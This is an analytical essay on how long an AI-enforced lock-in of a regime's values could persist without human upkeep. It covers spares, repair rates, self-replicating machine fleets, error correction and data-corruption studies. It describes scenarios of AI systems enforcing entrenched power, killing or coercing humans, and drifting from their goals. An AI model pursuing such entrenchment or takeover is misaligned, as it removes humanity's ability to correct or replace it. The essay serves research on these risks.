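# How long an AI-enforced lock-in would last without human maintenance

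## What an AI-enforced lock-in is and what it needs to keep running

An AI-enforced lock-in is a hypothetical situation in which artificial intelligence keeps some important feature of society, such as who rules or by what values, from changing for a very long time. Past rulers lost power because they died, their heirs wanted other things, or their soldiers changed sides. The idea interests philosophers and AI researchers because machines might remove these human causes. A lock-in's enforcer consists of the AI systems that maintain it and the hardware and machines they use. Upkeep is all the work that keeps the enforcer running: repair, replacement, refuelling, updating and supervision.

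*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) argues in detail that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically feasible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any chosen set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It mostly doesn't address whether anyone would want to build such an institution.

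Finnveden and his co-authors say that a feature of the future locks in at a certain moment if there was notable doubt beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability. They call it global value lock-in when the feature is the values of everyone powerful. It need not be eternal, but they are interested in cases that last at least millions of years. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) had described lock-in differently, as a point when key aspects of civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors object that this wording requires someone to specify who is unable to make the change. The worry is that a dictator with total power will never have a change of heart, even though one is always possible.

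The working definition in *Here Are The Pathways*, an overview of lock-in risks, is less demanding and requires stability over centuries, millennia or longer. The difference greatly affects how much upkeep is needed. A machine that needs a part replaced every ten years needs ten replacements in a century and a hundred thousand in a million years.

Human extinction also counts as a lock-in under the 2023 definition, but it needs no upkeep. Upkeep matters only when something must keep enforcing the outcome.

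### The argument for millions of years

Finnveden and his co-authors begin with how to preserve information about what the founders meant. A written constitution gives no guidance on cases its drafters never imagined, and nobody can now ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be an emulated human brain or a purpose-built AI that had spent a long time learning what its founders meant. Error correction, which uses redundant data to detect and undo small faults, would keep the mind's data intact, and copies in many places would protect it from fires and earthquakes.

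The institution must then act on what it has stored. Today it would have to delegate to people, who also care about survival, status and sex. With AGI it could delegate everything to machines built to pursue its goals. That requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Nobody has solved it yet. The authors think a lock-in needs only an easier version, because human-level AI would be enough and an institution without rivals could use slow and expensive methods. An AI system's goals could still change as it learns or is updated, which is called goal drift. To counter this, they propose frequent resets, supervision by copies that have been exposed to less new information, and majority votes.

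The last requirement is preventing disruption. The scenario assumes a "dominant institution" that has uncontested military and economic power and wants to keep it. To stay in place, it would have to stop other people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power of similar strength, and perhaps from leaving for parts of space it does not control. Natural disasters large enough to disrupt it are rare. On this account, an alien civilisation, the exhaustion of usable resources, or some physical upheaval of the universe as a whole could eventually end its rule.

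Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments on information and on disruption solid. They are somewhat less certain that AI systems would stay faithful. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot show that they have ruled out every source of drift. They are most confident about a lock-in of a few million years on Earth, because a society could last that long while remaining completely static. Leaving aliens aside, they think a trillion-year lock-in is more likely than not to be feasible, and even on a cautious reading they put the probability that it is feasible at 20% or more.

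A civilisation that freezes its technology protects its values, because a society that faces no new questions never has to reinterpret its principles. But its machines still wear out, so it must keep manufacturing the same chips, pumps and transformers from whatever ores are left.

### A constitution with machines behind it

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a shorter, more concrete version of the argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025). Suppose that after AGI arrives, one power, such as a country, company, alliance or world government, dominates the world and wants to make some constitution permanent. It could proceed as follows.

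1. It aligns an AGI with the constitution, so that the AGI understands the text and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives that AGI force. The AGI might run the country outright. Or all military and police machines might obey the constitution, watch for attempts to build disloyal machines, and refer unclear cases to the AGI.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the learned numbers that determine how a neural network behaves, in several locations.
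4. It reloads the original AGI to check that the systems doing the daily work, which go on learning, still hold their original goals.

MacAskill compares the reloading to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever the US Supreme Court has to interpret the Constitution. He concludes that with all this in place, the AI-enforced constitution could operate indefinitely. This doesn't strictly require a world hegemon. A single country could do the same at home, and two countries could bind themselves to a treaty if each could verify that the other's military and police machines were loyal to the treaty.

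Aligning the AGI is a task that can be completed, but robots have to patrol and sensors have to operate every day for as long as the lock-in lasts. Checking must also continue throughout, and every reload needs a working computer that can run a file made for computers from a much earlier era. If new hardware comes with a new AI system, someone must also make sure that the successor has the same loyalties as the old one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States might bind its own use of AI, warns that steering one AI system reliably is hard and that steering many generations of them would presumably be harder.

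AI enforcement is attractive because a regime can hardly ensure that its human supporters never waver, but could secure permanent loyalty from AI supporters much more easily, as MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). However, the AI supporters would also have to remain in working order.

### Where the argument relies on upkeep

*AGI and Lock-in* already relies on maintenance in its passage on spare copies. The institution is to keep everything important in many distant places, "replacing one at a time when something happens to it". From this the paper infers that only a global catastrophe or intelligent action could destroy the institution. It is right to leave out wear as long as something keeps making the replacements. Without them, wear would also become a global catastrophe over decades.

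AI systems could apparently make the replacements themselves. In a passage on pandemics, the paper says that an AI civilisation would not need to rely on humans for anything. This seems to include physical work as well as thinking, because the paper lists the production of energy and material goods among the tasks that loyal AI systems would take over. It assumes that the systems would be at least human-level at these tasks. Humans can produce energy and goods on a large scale, so machines as good as humans could too.

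That inference is valid, and it is legitimate to make a conditional claim, but the definition of AGI already assumes that most of the upkeep problem is solved. The argument about disruption, described as "solid", depends on a machine economy that can already mine, smelt, manufacture and repair. The paper also says that the right kind of AI might come some time after the first AGI, and that AI well below human level in some areas might be enough.

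MacAskill writes that digital minds do not age as bodies do and could persist indefinitely "given proper maintenance". Combined with perfect copying and the ability to move from old hardware to new, this could keep a mind's values unchanged for potentially millions of years. It would also require a supply of new hardware. The economist Robin Hanson had raised a related objection in 2022 in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson observed that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal but their values change a great deal, and that software also rots despite being immortal.

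Finnveden and colleagues consider what it would cost to have one AI system watch each human being. In 2022, eight of Nvidia's A100 chips rented for about $10 an hour, and together they probably matched or exceeded the computation of a human brain. Eight chips for each of eight billion people comes to 64 billion chips. The research group AI Impacts estimates that a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, lasts about five to seven years, so the enforcer would need roughly 9 to 13 billion new chips every year for as long as the lock-in lasted. Finnveden and colleagues think a lock-in would require far less than one watcher per person, and they expect computation to become much cheaper. The true number could therefore be several orders of magnitude smaller, though the enforcer would still need some new chips.

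### Four ways to be without human maintenance

An enforcer can lose its human maintenance workers because they die, refuse to work, or are replaced by machines. It can also keep their labor without their consent by forcing them to work. How long the lock-in lasts depends heavily on which of these happens.

Suppose first that every human is dead. This is the hardest case for the AI, because it has nobody left to bargain with, threaten or learn from. AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed all humans in a society like today's would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants, make the spare parts and hold much of the knowledge of chip-making in their heads. The AI would have to learn those skills beforehand and practise them to be sure of them, which people might notice. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR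 called an AI population self-sufficient if it could go on copying itself indefinitely after every human had suddenly died.

Finnveden et al. say that a disloyal population could seriously harm a dominant institution only through action, not inaction. That is true if machines already provide the essential services. If people still provide them, a strike at the power stations is one of the strongest forms of pressure the population can apply. The strikers still have their skills, but the institution must either make concessions or use force to get them back to work.

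Coerced workers could maintain an AI-enforced lock-in, for example by keeping the power grid running under guard. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and control it robustly while still depending on people for key physical tasks. AI Impacts is more doubtful, since the AI would need the cooperation of all the relevant experts, who are scattered around the globe. MacAskill describes the possibility of a regime designing its future citizens to approve of it, so that they would do the repairs willingly. Whether people are coerced or willing, the lifetime of the lock-in depends chiefly on their obedience, and the durability of the hardware matters less because they are there to renew it.

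The remaining possibility is that machines have replaced the workers. People may be alive and even comfortable, but nothing depends on them. Both long-run arguments need this condition if the lock-in is to outlast human cooperation. The machines must already be doing the work, because being able to do it is not enough. As Cotra notes, AI systems might be capable of running power plants through robots while humans, out of habit or caution, kept doing the job themselves. If those humans then died, there would be no robots in place to run the plants.

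A regime could also move through these conditions in sequence, coercing people until its machines could replace them. MacAskill calls the general pattern "lock-in escape velocity", in which each period of secure power provides the means to secure a longer one.

### Values in a vault and values in force

A lock-in lasts only while both its original values and the power to enforce them survive, and either can fail first. AI weights that encode the values might stay readable on a disk in a sealed vault long after the last computer able to run them had stopped, but they would then be a historical record and govern nobody. A fleet of armed robots might also continue enforcement after damage or further learning had changed its goals, but the original lock-in would be over.

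How much a temporary stop threatens the lock-in depends on its length. If the enforcer stopped for a week, its opponents could achieve little. If it stopped for a generation, they might build weapons, found a rival state and perhaps leave the planet. Restarting the enforcer from an archive after such a gap would save the lock-in only if nobody had taken advantage of the gap, and a person or machine would have to be there to restart it.

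Besides its archive, an enforcer therefore needs computing hardware to turn the stored values into decisions, electricity and cooling for the hardware, software that still runs on it, a supply chain that makes replacement parts, and human or robotic labour to fit them. These requirements depend on each other. For example, a robot that mends power lines needs power, and its own chips wear out too.

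### Failure and repair

A part's failure rate is the chance that it fails in a year of operation. In a data centre with 1,000 chips and a failure rate of 5%, about 50 chips will fail in the first year. An interruption is a fault that stops a job but clears after a reset or restart. A permanent failure leaves the part unusable until someone repairs or replaces it. Without people, an interruption can last as long as a permanent failure, because a frozen machine that has to be restarted by hand will stay frozen.

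The repair rate measures how quickly failed parts come back into service, in repairs per year. A crew that takes a month on average to restore a part has a repair rate of 12. Fast repair shortens each outage, but it also uses up parts. The data centre with 1,000 chips can keep that number steady as long as 50 good replacements arrive each year. If deliveries stop when 500 spares are in the warehouse, the spares will last about ten years, provided they do not decay on the shelf.

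## How failure rates, spare copies and repair set a system's lifetime

If nobody replaces the 50 chips that fail in the data centre's first year, slightly fewer fail in the second, because only 950 remain. With a constant failure rate f, the fraction still working after t years is

e^(−f·t)

where e is about 2.718. Engineers call this exponential survival. At 5% a year, half the chips are dead after 14 years and all but about seven after a century. The average chip lasts 1/f, or 20 years. The 5% is a round number that keeps the arithmetic simple. AI Impacts' estimate of five to seven years per GPU would imply a failure rate about three times as high.

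Under exponential survival, a part doesn't age, so a chip that has run for 30 years is as likely to survive the next year as a new one. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, notes that this model fits failures triggered by random outside events, such as cosmic rays. Most products instead have a failure rate that starts high and falls over the first weeks or months as defective units drop out. The rate then stays roughly flat for most of the useful life and climbs at the end as materials wear out. Plotted against age, it forms a bathtub-shaped curve.

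The Weibull curve adds ageing to the formula, so the surviving fraction becomes e^(−(t/a)^b), where a sets the time scale and b the shape. If b is 1, the failure rate is constant and the curve is exponential. If b is above 1, the failure rate rises with age. In a NIST example, car fuel pumps have a b of 1.5 and an a of 8,000 hours. At 800 hours of use a year, about 30% fail within five years.

Ageing most sharply reduces the number of parts that last much longer than average, and a lock-in would depend on those parts. Suppose two kinds of chip both last 20 years on average, but one never ages and the other wears out with a b of 3. After 60 years, 5% of the ageless chips still work, but only about one in 220 million of the ageing ones do.

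### Systems that need several parts

If a system stops as soon as any one of its parts stops, its failure rate is the sum of the parts' failure rates. An enforcer as a whole works this way because it needs all of its archive, computing hardware, power, software, supply chain and repair labour. If each of these six had one chance in a thousand per year of failing for good, the enforcer would last about 167 years on average.

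Each of the six usually has some slack. A data centre, for example, can lose many chips before it becomes useless. Engineers describe such a system as needing k of its n parts. In a worked example from Auburn University, a system has four units, each with a 95% chance of working. The chance that the system fails is about 1 in 160,000 if it needs only one working unit, and about 1 in 2,000 if it needs two.

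Those percentages are for a single mission of fixed length. Without repair, a large fleet drops from n working parts to k after about ln(n/k)/f years, where ln is the natural logarithm and f is the annual failure rate. At a 5% failure rate, a regime that needs half its original chips can run for about 14 years, whether it began with a thousand chips or a billion. If it needs only a tenth of them, it can run for about 46 years.

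### Why spares alone buy little time

Suppose the enforcer needs only one working copy of some machine and starts with n copies, all switched on. With n machines that can each fail, the first failure comes after 1/(n·f) years on average. The next takes another 1/((n−1)·f) years, and so on until the last machine, which lasts a further 1/f years by itself. For large n, these waiting times add up to about

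(ln n + 0.577)/f years.

Spare copies add little lifetime because a system's lifetime grows only with the logarithm of the number of copies. At a failure rate of 5% a year, ten copies last about 59 years, a thousand copies about 150 years and a million copies about 290 years. Doubling the number of copies adds about 14 years, however many there already are.

Even this estimate is too high, because it assumes that the machines don't age. If their chips wear out like those in the earlier comparison, the last of a million copies fails after about 54 years.

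Spares last longer if they are switched off until needed, which NIST calls a standby system. A million spares used one after another would last 20 million years if they did not decay in storage. But stored spares also fail. If each of n spares fails at rate s in storage and rate f in use, the total lifetime is about ln(1 + n·s/f)/s. With a storage failure rate of only 0.1% a year, a million spares last about 9,900 years, and a second million adds fewer than 700. Something must also take each spare out of storage and connect it, which is already a form of upkeep.

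### What repair changes

The simplest system with repair has two copies, such as two sites that store the same AI weights, and a crew that repairs failed copies at a rate m. Each copy can be used to restore the other, so the system is lost only if the second copy fails before the crew has restored the first.

Let T be the average time until loss when both copies are working, and U the average time until loss when only one is. With both working, the first failure comes after 1/(2f) years, so

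T = 1/(2f) + U.

With one copy working, two things can happen next: the crew finishes the repair, or the survivor fails. Together they occur at the rate f + m, so the wait is 1/(f+m) years. The crew wins the race with probability m/(f+m), and the system is then back where it started. Therefore

U = 1/(f+m) + (m/(f+m))·T.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

T = (m + 3f)/(2f²),

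or roughly m/(2f²) when repair is much faster than failure. Arslan (2023), in *Durability and Availability of Erasure-Coded Storage Systems with Concurrent Maintenance*, reaches the same formula by counting how many times the system recovers before it is finally lost.

At a failure rate of 5% a year, one of the two copies fails about every ten years. If a repair takes a week on average, so that m is 52, the other copy fails during the repair only about once in 1,040 times. The pair therefore gets through about 1,040 of these repairs, one per decade, and lasts about 10,400 years, compared with 30 years without repair.

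For n copies, the loss rate is approximately

n·f·(f/m)^(n−1)

per year. The term n·f is the rate at which some copy fails first. Each remaining copy must then fail before the repairs catch up, and each contributes a factor of f/m. The formula needs repairs to be much quicker than failures, and enough crews to work on every failed copy at once. Under those conditions three copies last about 7.2 million years. A spare that would have added a few years to an unrepaired system multiplies the life of a repaired one several hundredfold.

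This depends heavily on speed. If a repair takes a year instead of a week, two copies last 230 years.

A system's lifetime also depends on somebody noticing its faults. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, by Baker, Shah and colleagues, models a pair of mirrored disks and assumes that silent faults, such as a bad disk sector that nobody has tried to read, are five times as common as visible ones. Without checks for silent faults, the pair kept its data for 32 years on average. Having a program check the same disks three times a year raised that to about 6,100 years.

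Finally, the crew must be able to fix every kind of fault. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026), which presents a simulator of large AI clusters, reports that failed servers in such clusters usually go to automated repair first, and to human technicians if that doesn't work. Automated repair is faster but can fix fewer problems. Without technicians, the faults it can't fix would have a repair rate of zero.

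Even a small share of unrepairable faults can greatly shorten a system's lifetime. Suppose machines can repair 95% of faults within a week and nobody can repair the other 5%. Each copy then suffers an unrepairable fault once in 400 years on average. Two copies last a little over 200 years, compared with 10,400 if every fault could be repaired within a week, and three copies last about 350 years instead of 7.2 million. For an enforcer without human technicians, automating the last few kinds of repair may therefore be more valuable than making the common ones faster.

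### Shocks that hit every copy

In practice, copies share power lines, software, buildings and administrators, so one event can disable many of them at once. This is called a common-cause failure, and we have left it out so far by assuming that each copy fails for its own reasons.

Baker and colleagues cite a six-month log of faults in a group of 368 disk drives at Berkeley, in which a single power outage accounted for 22% of all machine restarts. They also describe a data centre in New York that was destroyed on 11 September 2001. A backup across a river took over its work correctly, but it relied on the same staff for upkeep. Chaos in the streets kept them from reaching it, and eventually it could not keep running unattended.

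Suppose a shock destroys every copy and the means of restoring it once every 10,000 years on average. In the formula, this adds 1 in 10,000 per year to the loss rate from ordinary failures. The table gives average lifetimes in years at a failure rate of 5%.

| Copies | No repair | One-week repairs | One-week repairs and a shared shock every 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 10,400 | 5,100 |
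| 3 | 37 | 7.2 million | 10,000 |
| 4 | 42 | 5.6 billion | 10,000 |

Repair doesn't help a single copy here, because once it is lost there is nothing to restore it from. Even with the shared shock, a third copy is worth having, but a fourth makes no visible difference, and neither would a thousand more. Once ordinary failures are rare enough, the system can last longer only if shared shocks become rarer or something survives them.

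*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges part of this. It treats independence as a fair assumption for small hardware errors but not for large-scale interference, such as a meteor that strikes a computer and damages all its bits at once. It proposes keeping copies far apart, which protects against a local fire or earthquake but not against a flaw in software that every site runs or an order that every site obeys.

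Baker and colleagues recommend that copies differ in hardware and software, and that different organisations run them, so that no single administrator can ruin them all. Independent administrators are a problem for a lock-in, though not for an ordinary archive, because they might come to disagree. An institution that wants to preserve one set of values could still vary the chips and operating systems while keeping the values identical, but it would probably want the same authority over every copy. A mistake by that authority could then reach all of them.

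If fatal events occur at a total rate of h per year, the chance of lasting a million years is e^(−1,000,000·h). For at least even odds, h must be no more than about 0.7 per million years, or one fatal event in roughly 1.4 million years. That total includes ordinary breakdowns and shared shocks across all six of the things an enforcer needs. If the six contributed equally, each would have to stay below about 0.12 fatal events per million years. With one fatal shock every 10,000 years on average, the chance of lasting a million years is less than one in 10^43.

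It would also be hard to know whether an enforcer had met this standard. The more reliable a product is, the harder it is to collect the failures needed to prove it, which NIST calls the paradox of reliability analysis. Testing many chips at once gets around this, since a million chips running for a year provide a million chip-years of evidence. But for shocks that hit the whole Earth, there is only one Earth to observe. By a common statistical rule, it takes about 4.3 million years without a shock to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.7 per million years. The geological record goes back that far for asteroid impacts and eruptions, but no comparable record exists for faults in AI software.

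### When the repairers wear out too

So far, this section has assumed that the repair rate m stays constant forever. Arslan states the assumption behind this, which is that when a device fails, "there is an external agent who can repair it". In today's data centres, that agent is a person or a company with staff. Engineers already model cases in which the repair equipment itself fails. *A Data-Assisted Reliability Model for Carrier-Assisted Cold Data Storage Systems* (Arslan, Peng and Goker, 2019) gives the robots that carry storage media a repair rate of their own, but this still requires something to repair the robots.

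Without people, machines have to build and repair the machines that do the building and repairing. The important quantity is then the replacement ratio R, the average number of working replacements a machine population makes for each machine that wears out. Such a population can be modeled as a birth-death process, which biologists use for individuals that reproduce and die at random. Here, a death is a machine wearing out and a birth is a new one entering service.

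Let d be the rate at which machines wear out. If they last ten years on average, d is 0.1 per year. New machines then appear at a rate of R·d for each existing one, and the population changes at the net rate (R−1)·d. When R is below one, its half-life is

ln 2/((1−R)·d) years.

A fleet that builds none of its own replacements has a half-life of about 7 years. If it builds 95% of them, a ratio of 0.95, the half-life is about 139 years, twenty times as long, but the fleet is still shrinking. For a half-life of a million years, the ratio would have to fall short of one by no more than seven parts in a million.

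Starting with a very large fleet doesn't help much either, because the lifetime grows only with the logarithm of the starting number, as it does with spare copies. *Stochastic models of population extinction* (Ovaskainen and Meerson, 2010), a review of the mathematics, gives the average time until a shrinking population of initial size N dies out as ln N/(d·(1−R)). For a million machines at a ratio R of 0.95, this gives about 2,800 years. The formula is an approximation for large populations, and a fuller calculation that allows for chance losses among the last few machines gives about 2,300 years.

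A shrinking repair fleet also protects the copies less. Suppose the repair rate starts at 52 per year and halves every 139 years, as the number of repair machines does. Two copies then have even odds of lasting about 730 years, compared with about 7,200 at a constant repair rate. For three copies, the figure drops from about 5 million years to a little over 1,100, so the third copy adds about four centuries instead of millions of years.

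At a ratio of exactly one, machines are built, on average, as fast as they fail, but their number fluctuates by chance and eventually reaches zero. The formula in Ovaskainen and Meerson for this case implies that a world with room for a million machines would lose them all after about 20,000 years.

When the ratio is above one, a population's chance of survival depends heavily on how many machines it starts with. At a ratio of 1.05 with unlimited room to grow, a population that starts with a single machine has a 95% chance of dying out, because that machine may well break before it has built anything. The chance is below 1% if it starts with 100 machines, and less than one in a billion billion if it starts with 1,000. A real fleet would hit a ceiling set by materials, energy or the number of machines it needed, and its average ratio there must settle at one. It could still recover from losses,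 because the ratio can rise above one again whenever the numbers fall. Ovaskainen and Meerson report that the expected time to extinction then grows exponentially with the ceiling, so a large population would practically never die out by chance.

This is the strongest mathematical support for the idea that a machine civilisation could outlast its makers. Raising the replacement ratio from 0.95 to 1.05 turns a lifetime of a few thousand years into one that chance alone will practically never end. The argument holds only if the machines can obtain every part they are made of. If a fleet relies on a stockpile of human-made chips, its ratio will fall when the stockpile runs out.

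Common causes limit this result too. If bad conditions affect all individuals together, the lifetime grows only as a power of the population size, which is far slower. *Population extinction in a fluctuating environment* (2008) found, in a model of shared random disturbances, that size gives no protection if the bad conditions last long enough. For machines, such conditions might be a decade of dust in the atmosphere or a design fault that takes years to find.

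Populations can also have a critical minimum size. Biologists speak of an Allee effect when small populations do worse than large ones, for instance because animals can't find mates. If a population falls below the critical size, deaths outnumber births and it usually dies out, even though it was growing when it was larger. A machine economy would probably have such a threshold too, because a chip factory needs many different specialised tools and can't run at a tenth of the speed with a tenth of them. A disaster that left too few machines to make the next generation would then be enough to end the economy, as the survivors wore out one by one over the following decades.

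### Which assumption fails first

A constant failure rate describes much real hardware poorly. Arslan reports that hard disks never settle into a steady failure rate. After a few years of use they begin to wear out and their failure rate climbs, and Weibull curves fit their failures better than exponential ones.

This matters a great deal for a system without repair, as the fall from 290 years to 54 showed, but much less for one with fast repair. Arslan cites a result that if parts fail independently and last much longer than a repair takes, the average time to loss depends on the parts' average life and barely on the shape of their failure curve. A fleet with a good mix of ages also needs a fairly steady number of replacements each year, even if each machine becomes more likely to fail as it ages. Problems arise when many machines enter service together and so wear out together, which is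 likely if a regime builds its whole infrastructure in one burst.

The assumption that faults are noticed and then properly fixed is also false today. Pattabiraman and colleagues use illustrative settings in which 40% of automated repairs and 20% of manual ones leave the fault in place while the system records a success. But an enforcer can reduce this problem by checking more often and testing machines after repair, and the disk example suggests that even three checks a year help a lot.

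The assumption that copies fail independently causes the most error when it is wrong, and it is wrong from the first day because machines share designs and power. Arslan mentions considerable evidence that disks from the same batch tend to fail together. Baker and colleagues represent such links with a single factor that shortens the time to the next failure once one copy has failed. They use a factor of ten as a conservative example, which reduces their estimated lifetime for two disks from 6,100 years to about 610. In the worst case they consider, such as a bug in the recovery software, each extra copy multiplies the lifetime by only ten, compared with about four million if failures were fully independent.

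Figures such as 7.2 million years are therefore useful for comparing designs but should not be read as forecasts. Arslan notes the same criticism of lifetime estimates for ordinary storage systems, whose designers need the estimates to hold for only a few years. Over a million years, an enforcer with fast repair and a replacement ratio above one would most likely fail because of something its copies and repair machines had in common.

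## Keeping the stored values and goals unchanged

Values should be the easiest part of an enforcer to preserve, because a computer can copy data exactly onto new hardware before the old hardware fails. Finnveden and colleagues consider this one of the most solid steps in their argument in *AGI and Lock-in*. Formation Research, which studies lock-in risks, fully accepts it and concludes that a digital ruler could preserve its control "in its exact state without error in perpetuity".

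The mathematics behind this is sound, but it applies only if something keeps checking the copies and rewriting the bad ones. It also covers only damage to data, and an AI system whose data is intact can still change its goals as it learns.

### How error correction works

The simplest method is to store each bit several times and use the majority value. If random damage hits the copies independently, the chance that it changes most of them falls exponentially with the number of copies.

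Majority voting uses a lot of storage. Error-correcting codes use less, by adding check bits that each depend on many data bits. If a few bits in a block flip, some check bits no longer match the data, and a computer can use the mismatches to work out which bits changed. Claude Shannon's noisy-channel theorem of 1948 gives the limit on how well such codes can do. If errors strike independently at a known rate, a fixed multiple of the original storage is enough to make the chance of failing to recover a message as small as you like, provided the message is long enough. When 1% of the bits flip, that multiple is only about 1.09. The theorem doesn't include a practical way to build the codes, but the best ones now come close to the limit.

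Protecting a calculation is harder, because an early error feeds into every later step. In the 1950s, John von Neumann worked out a solution, which is to split the calculation into parts, run each part on several different pieces of hardware, and pass on the most common answer. Each extra run cuts the chance of a wrong majority by a roughly constant factor, so the number of runs per part only has to grow with the logarithm of w, the number of operations in the original calculation. The protected calculation therefore takes about w log w operations. Going from a billion operations to a billion billion only doubles the runs per part. Finnveden and colleagues mention later schemes that need even fewer operations.

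### Correction is itself upkeep

Suppose a computer stores three copies of a bit, each with a 1% chance of flipping in any year. Once a year, it compares the copies and rewrites any copy that differs from the other two. The majority goes wrong only if at least two copies flip in the same year. The chance of that is about 0.03% per year, or about 3% over a century.

If nobody compares the three copies until the century is over, each copy has a 43% chance of being wrong by then. The majority is wrong about 40% of the time, so three unchecked copies are barely better than one.

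Even with the best possible error-correcting code, the archive needs more storage if errors are corrected less often. By the noisy-channel theorem, it needs at least 9% more storage with yearly correction, and about 79 times the original storage with one correction per century, because a bit that has had a hundred years to flip carries very little information about its starting value.

Real hardware flips bits far less often, but frequent voting still makes a large difference over longer periods. A neural network with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Suppose each bit has a one in 100 billion chance of flipping each day. With three copies and a daily vote, the result would contain about two wrong bits after a million years. With three copies and only a single vote at the end, it would contain about 630 million. With five copies and a daily vote, the chance of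 any wrong bits after a million years would be about one in 17 billion.

The claim that digital values could survive for millions of years is correct for an archive that something maintains. The daily vote needs electricity, a working processor and a medium that still accepts new data. Voting can't repair a dead disk, so replacing damaged copies one at a time also requires a supply of new disks. Fast repair gives the very long lifetimes that the repair formulas predict if new disks are available, but otherwise the archive lasts only as long as the material that holds it.

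### How long storage media last

Solid-state drives hold each bit as electric charge, which leaks away when the power is off. The usual industry standard, JEDEC's JESD218, requires a consumer drive that has used up its rated number of writes to keep its data for one year unpowered at 30°C. Data-centre drives, which have to survive heavier use, must keep their data for three months at 40°C. A lightly used drive can keep its data considerably longer.

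Hard disks hold their magnetic pattern for much longer than that, but the motor, bearings and reading heads sit in the same sealed case and may fail first. Makers of LTO cartridges, the standard archival tape, generally promise 30 years in cool, dry storage. The first LTO tapes went on sale in 2000, so none has reached that age yet.

Glass could last far longer than tape. Microsoft's Project Silica writes data inside glass with very short laser pulses. In results from 2026, a plate 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick held 4.8 terabytes, enough to store the trillion-weight network twice. The team also heated marked samples of a cheaper borosilicate glass to speed up their ageing, and estimated that the data would last more than 10,000 years. This estimate extrapolates from short oven tests and leaves out breakage, burial and theft. If it holds, keeping an archive for a million years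 would take about a hundred generations of glass, compared with about 33,000 of tape.

Even if the glass stays intact, the archive can't be used to enforce anything without working equipment to read it. LTO-10 tape drives, released in 2025, can't read even the previous generation's cartridges. Reading the glass takes an automated microscope and a computer running machine-learning software to decode the images.

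### Processors that miscalculate without warning

Operators of large data centres regularly find silent data corruption, in which a disk or chip produces wrong data without reporting an error. This gives reason to doubt Finnveden and colleagues' earlier remark that ordinary hardware is already so reliable that engineers rarely use error-corrected computation.

*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on how computers save data, cites two older field studies of storage. In 2007, the physics laboratory CERN wrote about 97 petabytes over six months and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted, or roughly one byte in a billion. NetApp, a storage company, tracked 1.53 million disk drives for 41 months and recorded over 400,000 cases in which data no longer matched their checksums. In 30,000 of these cases, the disk controller did not detect the error, and only a routine scan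 of the stored data found it.

Faults in processors are harder to catch. Meta (2025) reports silent corruption in about one device per thousand, compared with one per million for random bit flips. A chip may pass its checks when new and begin to miscalculate only after months of use, so Meta runs dedicated tests across its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days and quicker checks in between. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Govindaraju and Liu, 2025) estimates that defective chips pass factory tests at ten or more times the industry's target rate. Better factory testing would therefore help, but it wouldn't catch chips that go bad later.

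Many faulty GPUs start miscalculating only after deployment. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 GPUs that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had caught miscalculating. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared around a year after it. Once a GPU started miscalculating, its errors usually became more frequent. The chip vendor's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance. Error-correcting memory missed these faults because they arise in the arithmetic, and standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs.

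Lei, Zheng and colleagues, also at ByteDance, monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training for *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (2026) and found 18 incidents, which they traced to 13 faulty GPUs. In one incident, a GPU that should have returned a huge negative number sometimes returned a value near zero, sometimes a large positive one and sometimes infinity. Thirteen faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours is about one for every 300 years of GPU operation. At that rate, a fleet of a million GPUs would produce about 3,300 faulty ones a year. The true rate could well be higher, because nobody can count the errors that no check has caught.

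A faulty chip that only reads an AI system's weights can't damage them. It may produce a bad decision, but a healthy chip with the same weights would produce the right one. The danger to a lock-in is greater when the faulty chip writes data, for example while it corrects the archive or trains a successor. *TrainSDC* (2026) deliberately introduced such faults into training and found that some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and leave lasting damage.

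Von Neumann's method still works against these faults if the repeated runs use different chips, because a defective GPU tends to fail again on the same work. ByteDance's engineers already do something similar when they give two groups of GPUs identical work and look for the first point at which the results differ. Checking for faults need not take much computing time either, as the monitoring by Lei and colleagues slowed training by less than 1%. But an unattended enforcer would have no technicians to replace a defective GPU once it was found. Its chips would also become less reliable with age, so it would need more repeated runs while having fewer chips to run them on.

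### Goal drift

Error correction ensures that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly. As Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge, it does not protect against changes that result from correct processing. An enforcer has to learn facts about the world and adjust its rules of thumb. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and an AI system's values may be too. If so, learning could change them, and protecting a separate file of goals would not be enough to preserve them. Goals also depend on concepts. A system ordered to preserve democracy could keep the order word for word while its concept of democracy changed.

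Besides resets, majority votes and supervisors that have changed less, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests starting a fresh copy of the original system to judge hard cases. The institution could also halt philosophical inquiry, or even all technological progress.

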